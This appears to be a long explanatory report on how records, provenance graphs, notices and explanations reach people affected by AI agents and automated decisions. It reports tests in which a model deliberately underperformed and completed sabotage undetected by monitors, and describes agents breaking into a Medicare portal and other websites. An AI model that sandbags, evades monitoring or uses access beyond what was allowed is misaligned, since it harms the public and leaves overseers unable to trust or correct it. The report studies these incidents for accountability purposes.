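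### Why newer models may be harder to check

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely available model at the time. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, which means its chain of thought is less useful for detecting bad behaviour. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately perform badly without detection, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected by OpenAI's monitors.

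These tests measure what Astra can do under instruction, so they don't show that it hides its reasons in ordinary use. OpenAI also reports that Astra violates safety and security restrictions less often than Sol, and reports finding no sign of secret messages in the chain of thought. Even so, OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times and so can do more of their work without writing it down. Fortune (2026) reported that several outside safety experts feared other companies would copy and extend the technique until people could no longer follow the models' reasoning at all. The experts weren't necessarily claiming that the technique had made Astra itself harder to monitor.

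A hotel that wanted to choose an agent with a reliable chain of thought would have little evidence to guide its choice. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI report some results but use different measures. Outside researchers have evaluated 18 leading models, which suggests a common comparison is feasible.

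### Using an agent's account as partial evidence

An agent's account of its actions is still worth keeping because it can suggest what to investigate. Suppose the trace alone can't explain why the agent picked Omar's booking, but the chain of thought contains the sentence "Phone bookings are usually unpaid." The hotel can then check whether the agent picked the booking because it was made by phone, though the sentence doesn't prove that this was the reason. If the chain of thought didn't mention phone bookings, the hotel couldn't conclude that they played no part, because a chain of thought often omits things that influenced the model.

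The hotel can test the suspicion. It could give the same list of bookings to a copy of the agent that has no connection to the real booking system, and change only whether Omar booked by phone or online. It would have to run both versions many times, because an agent may act differently on each run. If the copy cancelled Omar's booking far more often when he had booked by phone, the hotel would have good evidence of the cause and a reason to contact every guest who had booked by phone. If there was no difference, the sentence in the chain of thought was probably not the reason.

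To establish what the agent did, the hotel should rely on the trace and the records of the systems the agent used. If the agent reports that it emailed Omar, someone can look for the email. The hotel should also tell Omar which parts of the explanation come from these records and which come only from the agent's text. It might write: "We have no record of a payment check. The agent's notes suggest that it assumed phone bookings were unpaid, but we have not confirmed this."

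There is a case for leaving out the second sentence until the hotel has tested it, because Omar may take it as the established cause, and a convincing but false reason could lead him to pursue the wrong problem. But if the notes referred to his nationality, withholding them could hide evidence of discrimination that he couldn't find any other way. The hotel should include an untested reason when it could affect his rights, as long as it says the reason is untested.

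## How records, monitoring and notices reach the people affected

When Omar turns up at the hotel on Saturday, he learns that its agent cancelled his booking. The hotel examines the trace because he complains. If he had stayed at home, the hotel might never have noticed that its agent was cancelling bookings without checking for payment.

Unless they are lucky, people affected by an agent's mistake learn of it only if someone records the action, checks the record, recognises the problem, identifies them and tells them in words they can use. Usually the organisation that runs the agent controls most of these steps and the people affected control none.

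| Step | Who controls it | How it could fail at the hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Record the action | The agent's developer and the hotel | Nobody logs the connection to the payment system |
| Check the record | The hotel, or monitoring software it has set up | Nobody opens the log unless a guest complains |
| Recognise the problem | Whoever checks the record | A successful cancellation looks like normal work |
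| Identify the people affected | The hotel | The log contains a booking number, but the hotel has deleted the guest's details |
| Tell them | The hotel | The message goes to an old address, or says only "booking status updated" |

If each step worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, people would hear about only a third of the mistakes that affected them.

### What a useful record holds

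A useful record identifies the agent, the person it acted for, the permission it had, the action it took, and the response it received. In Omar's case, that means the name and version of the booking agent, the manager's instruction, the right to cancel bookings, the command to cancel booking 4471, and the booking system's confirmation.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 71 works on the subject, also covers the documents an agent retrieves, its messages to other agents, and what it saves to memory and reads from it. Memory matters when the harm comes later, for example, if the letting agency's agent rejected Tom because of an old note.

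*Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, 2026) draws on interviews with ten AI governance practitioners and experts about companies that were rapidly adopting agents. It found that an agent usually runs with the access rights of the employee who created it, so the hotel's log might show that the manager cancelled Omar's booking herself. One interviewee, who works in healthcare, described a worse case, in which an employee who is allowed to see patients' health records creates an agent and shares it with a colleague who is not. The colleague then gets the records through the agent, and a log that showed only the agent's access rights would look normal. To inform the patients, the hospital would have to know who asked for the records and whose rights the agent used.

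### How provenance graphs differ from logs

Most agents' records are logs, which list events in the order they happened. Suppose the hotel's agent had opened a list of card payments two minutes before it cancelled Omar's room. Anyone reading the log would probably assume the agent had looked for his payment, though it may have opened the list to prepare a report for the accountant.

Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTrails*, present a program that turns a log into a provenance graph, a diagram that connects each action to the data it used and produced. The program collects identifiers, such as file names, web addresses or booking numbers, from the output of each step, and looks for them in later commands. It connects an output to a later action when

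K(eⱼ) ∩ refs(cᵢ) ≠ ∅ and j < i

Here eⱼ is the output of step j, K(eⱼ) is the set of identifiers in it, and refs(cᵢ) is the set of identifiers in the command at step i. The two sets must share at least one identifier, and the output must come before the command. The graph connects the weekend's bookings to the later command to cancel because the number 4471 appears in both. It doesn't connect the list of card payments to that command, since the list doesn't contain the number.

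The list may still have played a part despite the missing connection. If the agent had searched the card payments for 4471, found nothing and cancelled the room for that reason, the two steps might still share no identifier. The program therefore also looks for weaker matches, such as shared search terms, and lets a language model suggest changes to the graph. It keeps exact matches, possible matches and the model's changes distinct so readers can see how well supported each connection is.

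Wu and colleagues built the program for developers and demonstrated it on a physics calculation and an analysis of genetic data. They have marked 234 dependencies by hand in ten traces as a reference for testing the program, but have not yet completed a full evaluation.

Even a correct graph has to distinguish what influenced an action from what justified it, which Wang and colleagues treat as separate relations. If the agent cancelled Omar's room because his booking wasn't on the list of card payments, the list caused the cancellation but didn't justify it, because he had paid by bank transfer. Omar could lose his case if the hotel confused the two and told him that its agent had "checked the payment records".

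### Recorders in robots and vehicles

When a robot injures someone, investigators need a record of what it sensed and did. The draft IEEE transparency standard that Winfield and colleagues describe sets five levels for such records, each including the ones below it. The last column applies each level to an invented collision between a delivery robot and a cyclist.

| Level for accident investigators | What the draft requires of a robot | What investigators could learn |
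|---|---|---|
| 1 | A device that records the situation around the robot before and during an accident | The robot pulled out in front of the cyclist |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's movements | Its camera captured her, but it didn't brake |
| 3 | A log in an open or industry format that also includes high-level decisions | It decided to cross the road |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions | It had classified her as a parked bicycle |
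| 5 | Tools for visualising the log | The whole sequence, without having to write software to read it |

When the draft appeared in 2021, many robots had no log of the second kind, though manufacturers could have added one fairly easily. The fourth level was harder to meet because it required access to parts of the control system that designers don't normally expose. The car industry already had a standard for event data recorders, but robots in general had none.

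The cyclist gets much less information. The robot reaches level 1 for the public by identifying itself as a machine, and level 2 by providing warnings and information about the data it collects. She could therefore learn that the robot had filmed her, but she would have to rely on the investigators to tell her why it hit her.

Under the draft, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for any one group, so a manufacturer could comply by providing only a user manual. Winfield and colleagues warn that it would be misleading to call a system "compliant" without giving its level for each group.

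### Setting requirements before buying a system

A hotel or hospital can set stricter requirements when it chooses a system. Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, provide a form for setting these requirements and comparing products. They wrote it because the IEEE standard covers transparency broadly but includes few requirements for explanations.

The first questions on the form are whether the source code and training data are available, and whether the buyer can consult the developers and trusted experts in the field. The next are whether the explanations are reliable and why. Explanations are usually most reliable when they are generated from the decision-making software itself or from a log of what it did. Some systems instead generate them from a second model that imitates the decision-making software, so the explanations may include reasons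 that played no part in the decision. Developers can check for this with the kind of test that the hotel could run on phone bookings.

Other items cover how the system works in general, how well it performs, and which questions it can answer about particular cases. These questions include "why?", "why not?" and "what if?", as well as what would have changed the outcome and what would have left it the same. The form also records whether explanations suit the individual reader, state how confident the system was, and say how far they apply to other cases.

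None of the items covers whether anyone tells affected people that the system exists or how they can ask it a question. The hotel could buy an agent that scores excellently on these items, and Omar could still get only the receptionist's guess.

### Whose needs companies serve

Omar would find it easier to ask about the cancellation if he had received a message identifying the agent responsible. An agent identifier lets someone trace an action to a particular agent and to whoever is accountable for it. To look up the identifier, the hotel would also need an up-to-date list of its agents.

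Many companies don't seem to have an inventory of their AI agents. Elsayed and Jones report that some have thousands of agents, often created by employees without technical training, and few ways of keeping track of them. Almost all their interviewees considered an inventory essential. It would list which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active. Interviewees also wanted each agent to have an "agent card", similar to a nutrition label, that gives its owner, developer, level of autonomy, the tools and other agents it uses, and evidence that it can access only what it needs. The intended readers are executives, developers and security staff.

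Elsayed and Jones also surveyed 370 executives involved in AI governance about what would help them trust and verify agents' decisions. Of these executives, 80.2% rated automatic safeguards that block an agent when it breaks company policy as critical or highly critical, and 76.1% gave those ratings to audit trails of the agent's logic and sources. Human oversight of high-impact decisions was rated highly critical by 40%, but that figure excludes "critical" ratings, so it isn't comparable with the other two.

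An automatic block could protect Omar better than any notice if the hotel had a rule against cancelling rooms without checking every form of payment. An audit trail would help him only if somebody opened it for him. None of the measures in the study involves telling people outside the company what an agent has done to them. The study was about companies' needs and included no affected people, so this omission doesn't show that executives are indifferent to them. But it does show that if buyers get the tools they ask for, those tools are likely to serve the companies more than the people affected. Both researchers work for Credo AI, an AI governance company with a commercial interest in such tools.

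### What people can find in public

A public register lists the automated systems an organisation uses. People can consult it before they know whether a system has affected them, so it doesn't depend on anyone recognising a mistake and sending a notice.

The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the country's information regulator, tested how much people can find out about automated decisions from government websites. The OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* covers 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. In October 2025, the regulator ran simple searches that a member of the public might try. Four agencies (17%) disclosed in their official publications that they automated decisions, but didn't make clear how. Nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and ten didn't mention it.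 None had published policies or guidelines on automating decisions.

The 17% figure may understate the share of agencies using automation that disclosed it, because an agency may have the authority to automate decisions without using it, and the regulator didn't ask the agencies whether they did. News reports and other outside sources suggested that two agencies probably used automation in addition to the four that disclosed it. If only those six use it, two thirds of them disclosed it, compared with about one in six if all 23 do. Someone looking at the websites can't tell which is closer to the truth, and the regulator's report doesn't help because it doesn't name the agencies.

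Australian law gives agencies a reason to publish more. An agency must not disadvantage someone under an unpublished rule if that person could lawfully have avoided the disadvantage had they known the rule. This could protect someone who lost benefits because of an unpublished assumption in a computer program, but they would first have to discover the assumption.

The regulator recommends that agencies publish a list of the decisions they automate, with easy-to-understand examples. According to a law firm's summary of the review on Mondaq, some agencies already offer readable case studies or mention automation in the privacy notices people receive when they hand over their data. Those notices are more likely to reach people who would never think to look for a register.

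### The Medicare case

A register wouldn't have helped Australians anticipate the June 2026 incident on a Medicare website, because the agent responsible didn't belong to their government. It was an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, and OpenAI had assigned it to research medical spending. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), it opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system.

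The Australian government later tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct who knew what and when. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files* also covers the report made to the government's cybersecurity centre, and Engadget's *OpenAI's agent hacked into an Australian government website* gives the date the minister heard about the incident.

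| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the agent opened the files |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability and report it to the cybersecurity centre | 88 |
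| 17 September | The minister for government services hears of it | 90 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI was responsible for 83 of the 97 days. It had kept the records but found the incident only when it reviewed "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", after other OpenAI agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Services Australia's monitoring seems to have missed it too. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the agency might not have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

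Kwon told the same hearing that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He called its response "not good enough" and said the company had learned that it was "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Wanting to understand more was a weak reason to keep Services Australia waiting, because the agency had its own records of the portal and could have helped to establish the facts. It could also have started to secure the site in August.

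The email also went to a poorly chosen address, a mailbox for security tips from the public that staff checked once a day. OpenAI had better contacts. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Australia's deputy prime minister about a week earlier, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a news report copied by the aggregator HeadTopics.

### What Australians heard, and what came out later

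In the announcement on 24 September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that investigators didn't believe the agent had accessed personal information "at this stage". He said that the portal contained non-sensitive statistics, such as spending figures, and that the investigation was continuing. This told people with a Medicare record what most of them would want to know first. But SBS News headlined its report *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), and someone who read only the headline could easily have thought that an agent had opened patients' files.

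OpenAI told the public that its review had found no evidence of access to patient records, and that the information accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). Its email to Services Australia had also mentioned parts of internal program files and settings, and a small test file the agent had created on the server. Most patients wouldn't need those details, but would benefit more from knowing whether anyone other than OpenAI had confirmed that their records were safe, which is why the government's forensic investigation mattered.

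Some of the early reassurances were also incomplete. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said that the agent's contact with three other government websites appeared "entirely normal". The documents tabled in November show that it had first tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state websites, some of it non-public.

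Corrections like these come with early notice. An organisation can reduce the confusion by stating what it hasn't yet established and when it will report again. It can also notify the operator of a damaged system at once, and the public when it knows whether people need to do anything. In the Medicare case, even the operator waited nearly three months for notice.

OpenAI apologised to Australians in late September (SBS News, *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites*, 2026). It has promised to notify organisations immediately in future and to give them regular updates. By the October hearing, it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. It was still searching about 50 petabytes of records for other incidents, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. Few organisations that use agents could afford to search on that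 scale, so they would have to notice mistakes sooner.

Companies have so far decided for themselves whether to disclose such incidents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, a Czech report from November. Australia plans to change this with a law in 2027. A rapid government review made 18 recommendations, including mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within set deadlines (Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, a Romanian report that draws on the BBC). The government accepted all 18. HeadTopics reports that it is still unclear how long the deadline will be, and that companies that report in time should get some protection from penalties. A deadline would have shortened the longest delay in the Medicare case. But the people affected learn of a report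 to the government only if officials pass it on, which took officials two weeks in September.

### Who should see the record

Omar needs only the entries about his own booking, without the other guests' details. Explanations can also reveal private information. Winfield and colleagues give the example of a robot teddy bear whose account of its behaviour might disclose something about the child who owns it.

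Designers can avoid much of the privacy risk by keeping personal data out of the record, but then nobody can use it to find the people affected. Winfield and colleagues describe an imaginary hospital cleaning robot that logs its high-level decisions and no personal data. If it blocked a corridor and delayed several patients, investigators could work out why it stopped, but the hospital couldn't tell from the log which patients to inform. The hospital would need a separate record of who was in the corridor, with tighter limits on who could open it and how long the hospital kept it.

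Security is a good reason to withhold technical details, since a full log of an intrusion could help someone repeat it, but a much weaker reason to withhold the fact that the intrusion happened. Albanese could tell Australians what kind of information the agent had reached without explaining how to reach it. A short delay may be justified while the operator secures its system, but the operator can only do that if it is told promptly.

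Companies may also object that a log reveals trade secrets, such as the instructions they give their agents. They can often avoid this by giving a short account of what the agent did instead. The hotel can tell Omar whether its agent looked for his payment without revealing a trade secret, and he can contest the cancellation without seeing how the developer built the agent. Where a trade secret is hard to separate from the reason for a decision, a court or regulator can examine both, as EU law already provides for personal data.

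An independent auditor can do the same for records that affected people can't see or wouldn't understand. But the auditor has to trust that the company hasn't altered them. Software can make changes detectable by giving each entry a code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code, so that an altered entry no longer matches the recorded codes. The company would also have to give copies of the codes to someone else, because otherwise it could change an entry and recalculate them all. Wang and colleagues found such protection reported for few of the systems they reviewed. An auditor can't use the codes to detect an action that nobody logged, so they would also compare the agent's log with those of the systems it used.

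Outsiders have already found incidents that OpenAI had not made public. Engadget reports that Transluce, a non-profit research lab, found that OpenAI's agents tried in May 2026 to get into a digital library at the University of New Mexico and Data USA, a public data site. Australia's planned regulator will carry out its own evaluations of AI models, according to Computertrends. Such evaluations might show that a model tends to skip payment checks, but the regulator would still need the hotel's records to find out whether the model skipped Omar's.

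## What tests of explained decisions show about people without technical training

Suppose Irene's lender sends her a clear, accurate letter explaining why it refused her a loan. She may like the letter, trust the lender more and feel that she understands the decision, yet not notice that one of her two missed payments was her bank's mistake. The letter would still pass a test that measured only how she felt about it.

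### What researchers can measure

The table shows six measures applied to Irene. Her lender scores applicants by halving their income in thousands of pounds and subtracting two points for each missed payment. It accepts anyone who scores at least 12.

| Measure | What a researcher might ask or observe | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Felt understanding | "How well do you understand why we refused you?", on a scale from 1 to 7 | People often misjudge what they understand |
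| Tested understanding | "Would we accept someone who earns £34,000 and has missed three payments?" (No, the score is 11) | She may guess |
| Trust | "I am confident that the lender's process is reliable" | Trust in a bad system does harm |
| Perceived fairness | "The lender treated me fairly" | A considerate letter can make an unfair decision seem fair |
| Ability to act | She chooses a change, and the researcher checks whether it would get her accepted | She may be unable to make the change in real life |
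| Ability to spot and contest a wrong decision | Whether she objects when the lender's data are false, and accepts the decision when they are true | The researcher has to know which decisions are wrong |

A test of understanding can miss a mistake if it asks about the wrong cases. Suppose Irene wrongly concludes that the lender accepts anyone who earns at least £32,000. She would still predict correctly that it would refuse someone who earns £25,000 and has missed one payment, and accept someone who earns £40,000 and has missed two. Her mistake would show only in a case like the £34,000 applicant, whose missed payments outweigh their income.

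How well people feel they understand a prediction can depend on where they think it came from. In an online experiment on loan repayment, people found identical predictions less interpretable when they believed a statistical model, rather than an analyst, had made them.

Many experiments ask people to imagine a decision or to judge one about a fictional person, which makes error detection especially hard to study. A real applicant knows whether she paid her bills on time, but a participant playing her knows only what the researcher has written, and can't spot a false entry unless the researcher supplies something that contradicts it. Participants can also tick "I would appeal" with almost no effort, whereas a real appeal takes time, paperwork and sometimes money.

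Researchers often recruit participants through websites that pay people to answer questionnaires. These participants earn more per hour if they finish quickly, and they are used to reading instructions on a screen. A real applicant may be upset or short of time, but has a much stronger reason to reread the decision letter. Results from paid participants could therefore overstate or understate how well real applicants understand an explanation.

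### Liking an explanation and learning from it

In *From Philosophy to Interfaces*, Sovrano and Vitali (2021) tested explanations of a refused loan on 103 people recruited through the website Prolific. The participants read about John, a fictional bank customer. About half saw a fixed text explaining what in his credit record had led to the refusal. The others saw the same text but could click on terms to open short summaries answering questions such as "why?", "how?" and "what for?". Everyone then answered seven questions, including what an "inquiry" is in a credit record and which kind affects John's score. The group with the fixed text could search the web, so that both groups had access to similar information.

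Sovrano and Vitali kept the answers of 97 participants. Those with the clickable version answered more questions correctly, but their satisfaction scores looked slightly lower, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. They also found the information significantly more cumbersome. The typical participant also seems to have spent about two minutes longer on questions meant to take about four. The researchers suggest that learning takes effort, and that people paid to complete a test may dislike anything that slows them down. A customer who badly wanted the loan might have welcomed the extra reading.

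The gain in understanding is uncertain. The reported p-value was 0.036, which means that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time, but it came from a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement. A two-sided test would have given about 0.07, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. None of the seven questions covered whether the refusal was correct or how John could challenge it.

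*Information That Matters* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) describes other studies that found similar mismatches. Szymanski and colleagues found that lay users preferred visual explanations to text but had trouble interpreting them correctly. Bertrand and colleagues found that SHAP attributions for an automated financial adviser's recommendations did not improve people's understanding or help them trust the recommendations appropriately.

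Results can also differ from one kind of decision to another. Cheng and colleagues found that interactive explanations helped lay people understand a student admissions system, but Bove and colleagues found that interactive explanations for car insurance made comprehension worse.

People can like an explanation without learning anything from it, perhaps because it seems considerate or uses familiar words. Learning something can also leave them less satisfied. Schmude and colleagues interviewed 24 people about AI systems and answered their questions. Afterwards, four felt that they understood the system better and six felt that they understood it less. One job-seeker said, "Because we talked, I realized that I don't understand it." A questionnaire would record this as a failure, although the job-seeker had arguably made progress.

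### Why fewer appeals can be a bad sign

An organisation may judge its explanations by whether people stop appealing. The following invented example shows why this is a mistake.

Suppose 1,000 people receive refusals, 100 of them wrong. Without an explanation, people can't tell which refusals are wrong, and they contest half of the wrong ones and half of the right ones. Explanation A, a warm letter about how carefully the organisation considers every case, lowers both rates to 30%. Explanation B sets out the facts and the rule the system used. People who read it contest 60% of the wrong refusals and 20% of the right ones.

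| | Wrong refusals contested (of 100) | Right refusals contested (of 900) | Total contested | Share of challenges that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50 | 450 | 500 | 10% |
| Explanation A | 30 | 270 | 300 | 10% |
| Explanation B | 60 | 180 | 240 | 25% |

Both explanations reduce the total number of appeals, so an organisation that counts only appeals would consider both a success. But people who read A leave 70 wrong refusals unchallenged, 20 more than people given no explanation, while people who read B leave 40. Only B helps people tell wrong decisions from right ones. Researchers can measure this by subtracting the appeal rate for right decisions from the appeal rate for wrong ones. The difference is 0 without an explanation, 0 with A and 40 percentage points with B.

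B doesn't always reduce the total. If w is the share of decisions that are wrong, people who read B contest this share of all decisions:

0.6w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.2 + 0.4w

With B, the appeal rate exceeds the original 50% once more than three quarters of the decisions are wrong. Michigan's agency later reversed 85% of its automated fraud findings. If these rates had applied there, B would have raised appeals from 50% to 54%, and officials who wanted fewer appeals would have called B a failure.

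People also have reasons to contest a decision besides correcting an error. The article *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* distinguishes the practical value of contesting, which is correcting errors, from its value in respecting the dignity of the people involved. On this view, someone who challenges a correct decision and gets a proper hearing has gained something, so even B's reduction in challenges to correct decisions is not purely a benefit.

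### An imagined court ruling

In 2026, researchers at UCD Smurfit School and Trinity College Dublin reported a fall in intended appeals. They asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI, according to UCD Smurfit School's press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation.

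On seven-point scales, participants' confidence that the process was reliable, which the researchers call cognitive trust, rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. Their emotional confidence in the process rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among those who read how the AI worked and 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation.

With an explanation, scores were all fairly close to 4, the middle of the scale, so participants went from distrustful to roughly neutral. On average, they still leaned towards appealing.

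UCD Smurfit School mentions no version of the story in which the court was wrong, and gives no separate results for right and wrong rulings. The paper, which the school offers by email, may contain more detail. The published figures do not show whether the explanations worked like A or like B. But participants who imagine a case have no facts of their own to check the explanation against, so they probably could not have told a wrong ruling from a right one.

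The researchers also found that feeling treated with respect accounted for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. A courteous letter with no information might have had some of the same effect, but the release doesn't mention a group that received one. The school suggests that explanations could strengthen trust in courts that use AI and make their decisions seem more legitimate. The same effect would also discourage people from challenging wrong rulings.

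The study is also only indirect evidence about autonomous systems, because the AI assisted the court rather than deciding alone. People might react differently if they believed nobody had checked the ruling.

### When the system gives wrong advice

Kahr, Rooks and colleagues tested whether people trust an AI model more when it is accurate. Participants estimated prison sentences for 20 criminal cases with advice from either an accurate or an inaccurate model, and those with the accurate model trusted it significantly more. Human-like explanations made no overall difference to trust, but they did increase trust in the accurate model.

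In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) compared forms of explanation by asking 288 online participants to each accept or reject eight loan requests. Some worked without AI, and some saw only an AI's recommendation with its confidence and accuracy figures. Others also saw similar cases, a factor attribution, a rule or a counterfactual. Factor attributions did not make people's decisions more accurate than the other kinds of help. Counterfactuals improved accuracy overall, although participants found them harder to understand.

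A lender that asked people which explanation they found clearest might therefore reject the one that helped most. Yurrita et al. (2023) saw a similar reaction to counterfactuals while preparing the main experiment in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. They showed 58 people five explanations of a fictional home loan refusal and asked which two were easiest to understand. A counterfactual alone got the fewest votes (14%), while a counterfactual combined with an attribution got the most (29%). The combination also came first when participants chose the explanations that would best help someone to act or to contest the decision. The survey only collected opinions, though, and no participant had to act on an explanation or contest a decision.

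Counterfactuals led to better results in Cau and Spano's experiment at least partly because they made people more likely to follow the AI, which helped when it was right. An applicant like Irene needs help when the system is wrong, and the earlier experiments that Cau and Spano review suggest that an explanation can persuade people to agree with a system without helping them judge whether they should. In one, people predicted strangers' incomes. Seeing similar cases made them more accurate when the AI was right, while seeing factor attributions tended to make them follow it too readily when it was wrong. In another, on stock trading, people who saw similar cases were more likely to follow a confident but mistaken AI than people who saw attributions or rules.

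In all these experiments, participants acted as the lender, the judge or the trader. They could reject the AI's advice, and they saw several cases, so they had some chance of learning when the advice was unreliable. Irene sees one decision and can't overrule it. But she knows facts about herself that the lender may have got wrong, and the experiments didn't give participants any such knowledge.

### Fairness, human oversight and the chance to appeal

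For the main experiment, Yurrita et al. asked 267 people to read about Kim, a fictional loan applicant. They used someone other than the participants themselves because people tend to call a decision unfair when it goes against them. The story varied in four ways:

- **Explanation:** Participants either learned how much each piece of information counted and what would have got the loan approved, or saw only what information Kim had to provide.
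- **Human oversight:** The process was either fully automated or included a bank employee, who stepped in when the system was unsure.
- **Appeal:** Kim couldn't appeal, could object and send more information to the same decision-maker, or could ask a different person to decide afresh.
- **Stakes:** The loan was for a house or for a holiday.

*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* reports that explanations improved informational fairness, or how fairly the process keeps people informed. The chance to appeal improved procedural fairness, or how fair the procedure itself seemed. The paper reports no evidence that human oversight had an effect.

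That last result is relevant to whether people need more explanation when no human reviews a decision, but it can't settle the question. The bank employee in the story looked only at uncertain cases, so participants may not have considered this much of a check. The process might have seemed fairer if the employee had examined every application. The experiment also measured how fair the process seemed, not how well the employee protected Kim from mistakes.

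A good explanation can also make a decision seem less fair. Yurrita et al. cite work by Schoeffer and colleagues in which explanations made people feel better informed but also led them to question the procedure. If a lender penalises applicants for living in a certain district, an explanation that reveals this should lower people's opinion of the lender. An explanation that hid the penalty would score better on a test that treated higher perceived fairness as the goal.

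When Yurrita et al. asked the 58 people in the preliminary survey what they would contest, 28 mentioned the factors behind the decision or their weights. Ten objected to the use of AI, which some thought couldn't consider individual circumstances. An attribution gives people something specific to say about the weights. People who think software shouldn't have made the decision need to know why the lender chose to use it, and neither an attribution nor a counterfactual includes that reason.

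In a separate paper, *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Yurrita (2023) proposes explanations that also cover why an organisation developed and deployed a system. Yurrita argues that researchers should study how explanations affect perceived fairness in connection with people's right to contest decisions, and criticises most studies for treating explanations as an end in themselves.

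Doubts about AI's judgement also came up in workshops that researchers from Google and the market research firm Ipsos held in late 2019. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) describes five three-hour workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the UK and the US. After an introduction to AI, participants discussed organisations that were considering it for diagnosing strokes, screening job applicants, scoring credit or law enforcement. In each case they chose among three systems that differed mainly in accuracy and in how easily people could get an explanation, appeal or have someone oversee the system.

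The participants thought AI was good at mechanical tasks and at applying rigid criteria, but largely incapable of subjective or morally complex judgements. They worried that it would make institutions less flexible and less compassionate. Woodruff and colleagues use "negotiability" to mean the ability to go beyond formal criteria and work flexibly around a system. Howard's ward manager offers him this when she changes his shift because his daughter is ill, but a program could explain all its rules to him without allowing any such exception.

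Woodruff and colleagues cite research with citizens' juries in the UK, in which members of the public hear expert evidence and then deliberate. The jurors considered accuracy more important than explanation in healthcare, but not in the other situations they discussed. This makes sense for a stroke patient, who needs the right treatment immediately and has no time to contest the diagnosis. A rejected job applicant has more time and may be able to use an explanation to get the decision changed.

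The workshops took place three years before the release of ChatGPT, and most participants did not see the scenarios as common in their own lives. The researchers also exaggerated some trade-offs between accuracy and transparency to encourage discussion. The workshops are therefore a better guide to the reasons people give than to how many people hold each view today.

### What affected people want to know

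Schmude and colleagues let people ask their own questions, whereas in most of these experiments the researchers decided in advance what to explain. They conducted 24 interviews in German, all but one in person. Half were about software that Austria's public employment agency commissioned to predict job-seekers' chances of finding work. The agency put the software on hold in 2021 without ever using it. The other interviews were about a wristband that monitors older people and raises an alarm when they fall. The participants were aged 25 to 89 and included job-seekers, job counsellors, retired people and care workers. They had little or no experience with AI.

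Each participant imagined voting in a small referendum on whether to adopt the system. Beforehand, they could question the researcher in two 15-minute periods. In the second, they also had a list of sample questions from AI developers and designers.

Many of the participants' questions were about matters that explanations of a single decision leave out. They asked 18 questions about why anyone wanted to introduce the system, only two about possible misuse, and 28 about how the system would fit into the organisation, including who would have access to the data and how mistakes could be corrected. One job-seeker wanted to know whether there was a right of appeal.

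People who saw high risks tended to ask about the intentions behind a system, while those who saw low risks asked more about how it worked. Eleven of the twelve people who discussed the wristband voted for it. Of the twelve who discussed the employment software, five voted for it, six voted against it and one declined to vote.

Most questions about the system's data came up only after participants had read the list of sample questions, so the list drew their attention to something they might have overlooked. But it also contained terms they didn't know. One job-seeker didn't understand the word "trained" in the question about what data the system "was trained on". A letter that used the word without explaining it would probably have confused this person too.

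Nine participants became more confident in their vote, although only four felt they understood the system better. Schmude and colleagues did not test what the participants had learned, so it is unclear whether the extra confidence was justified.

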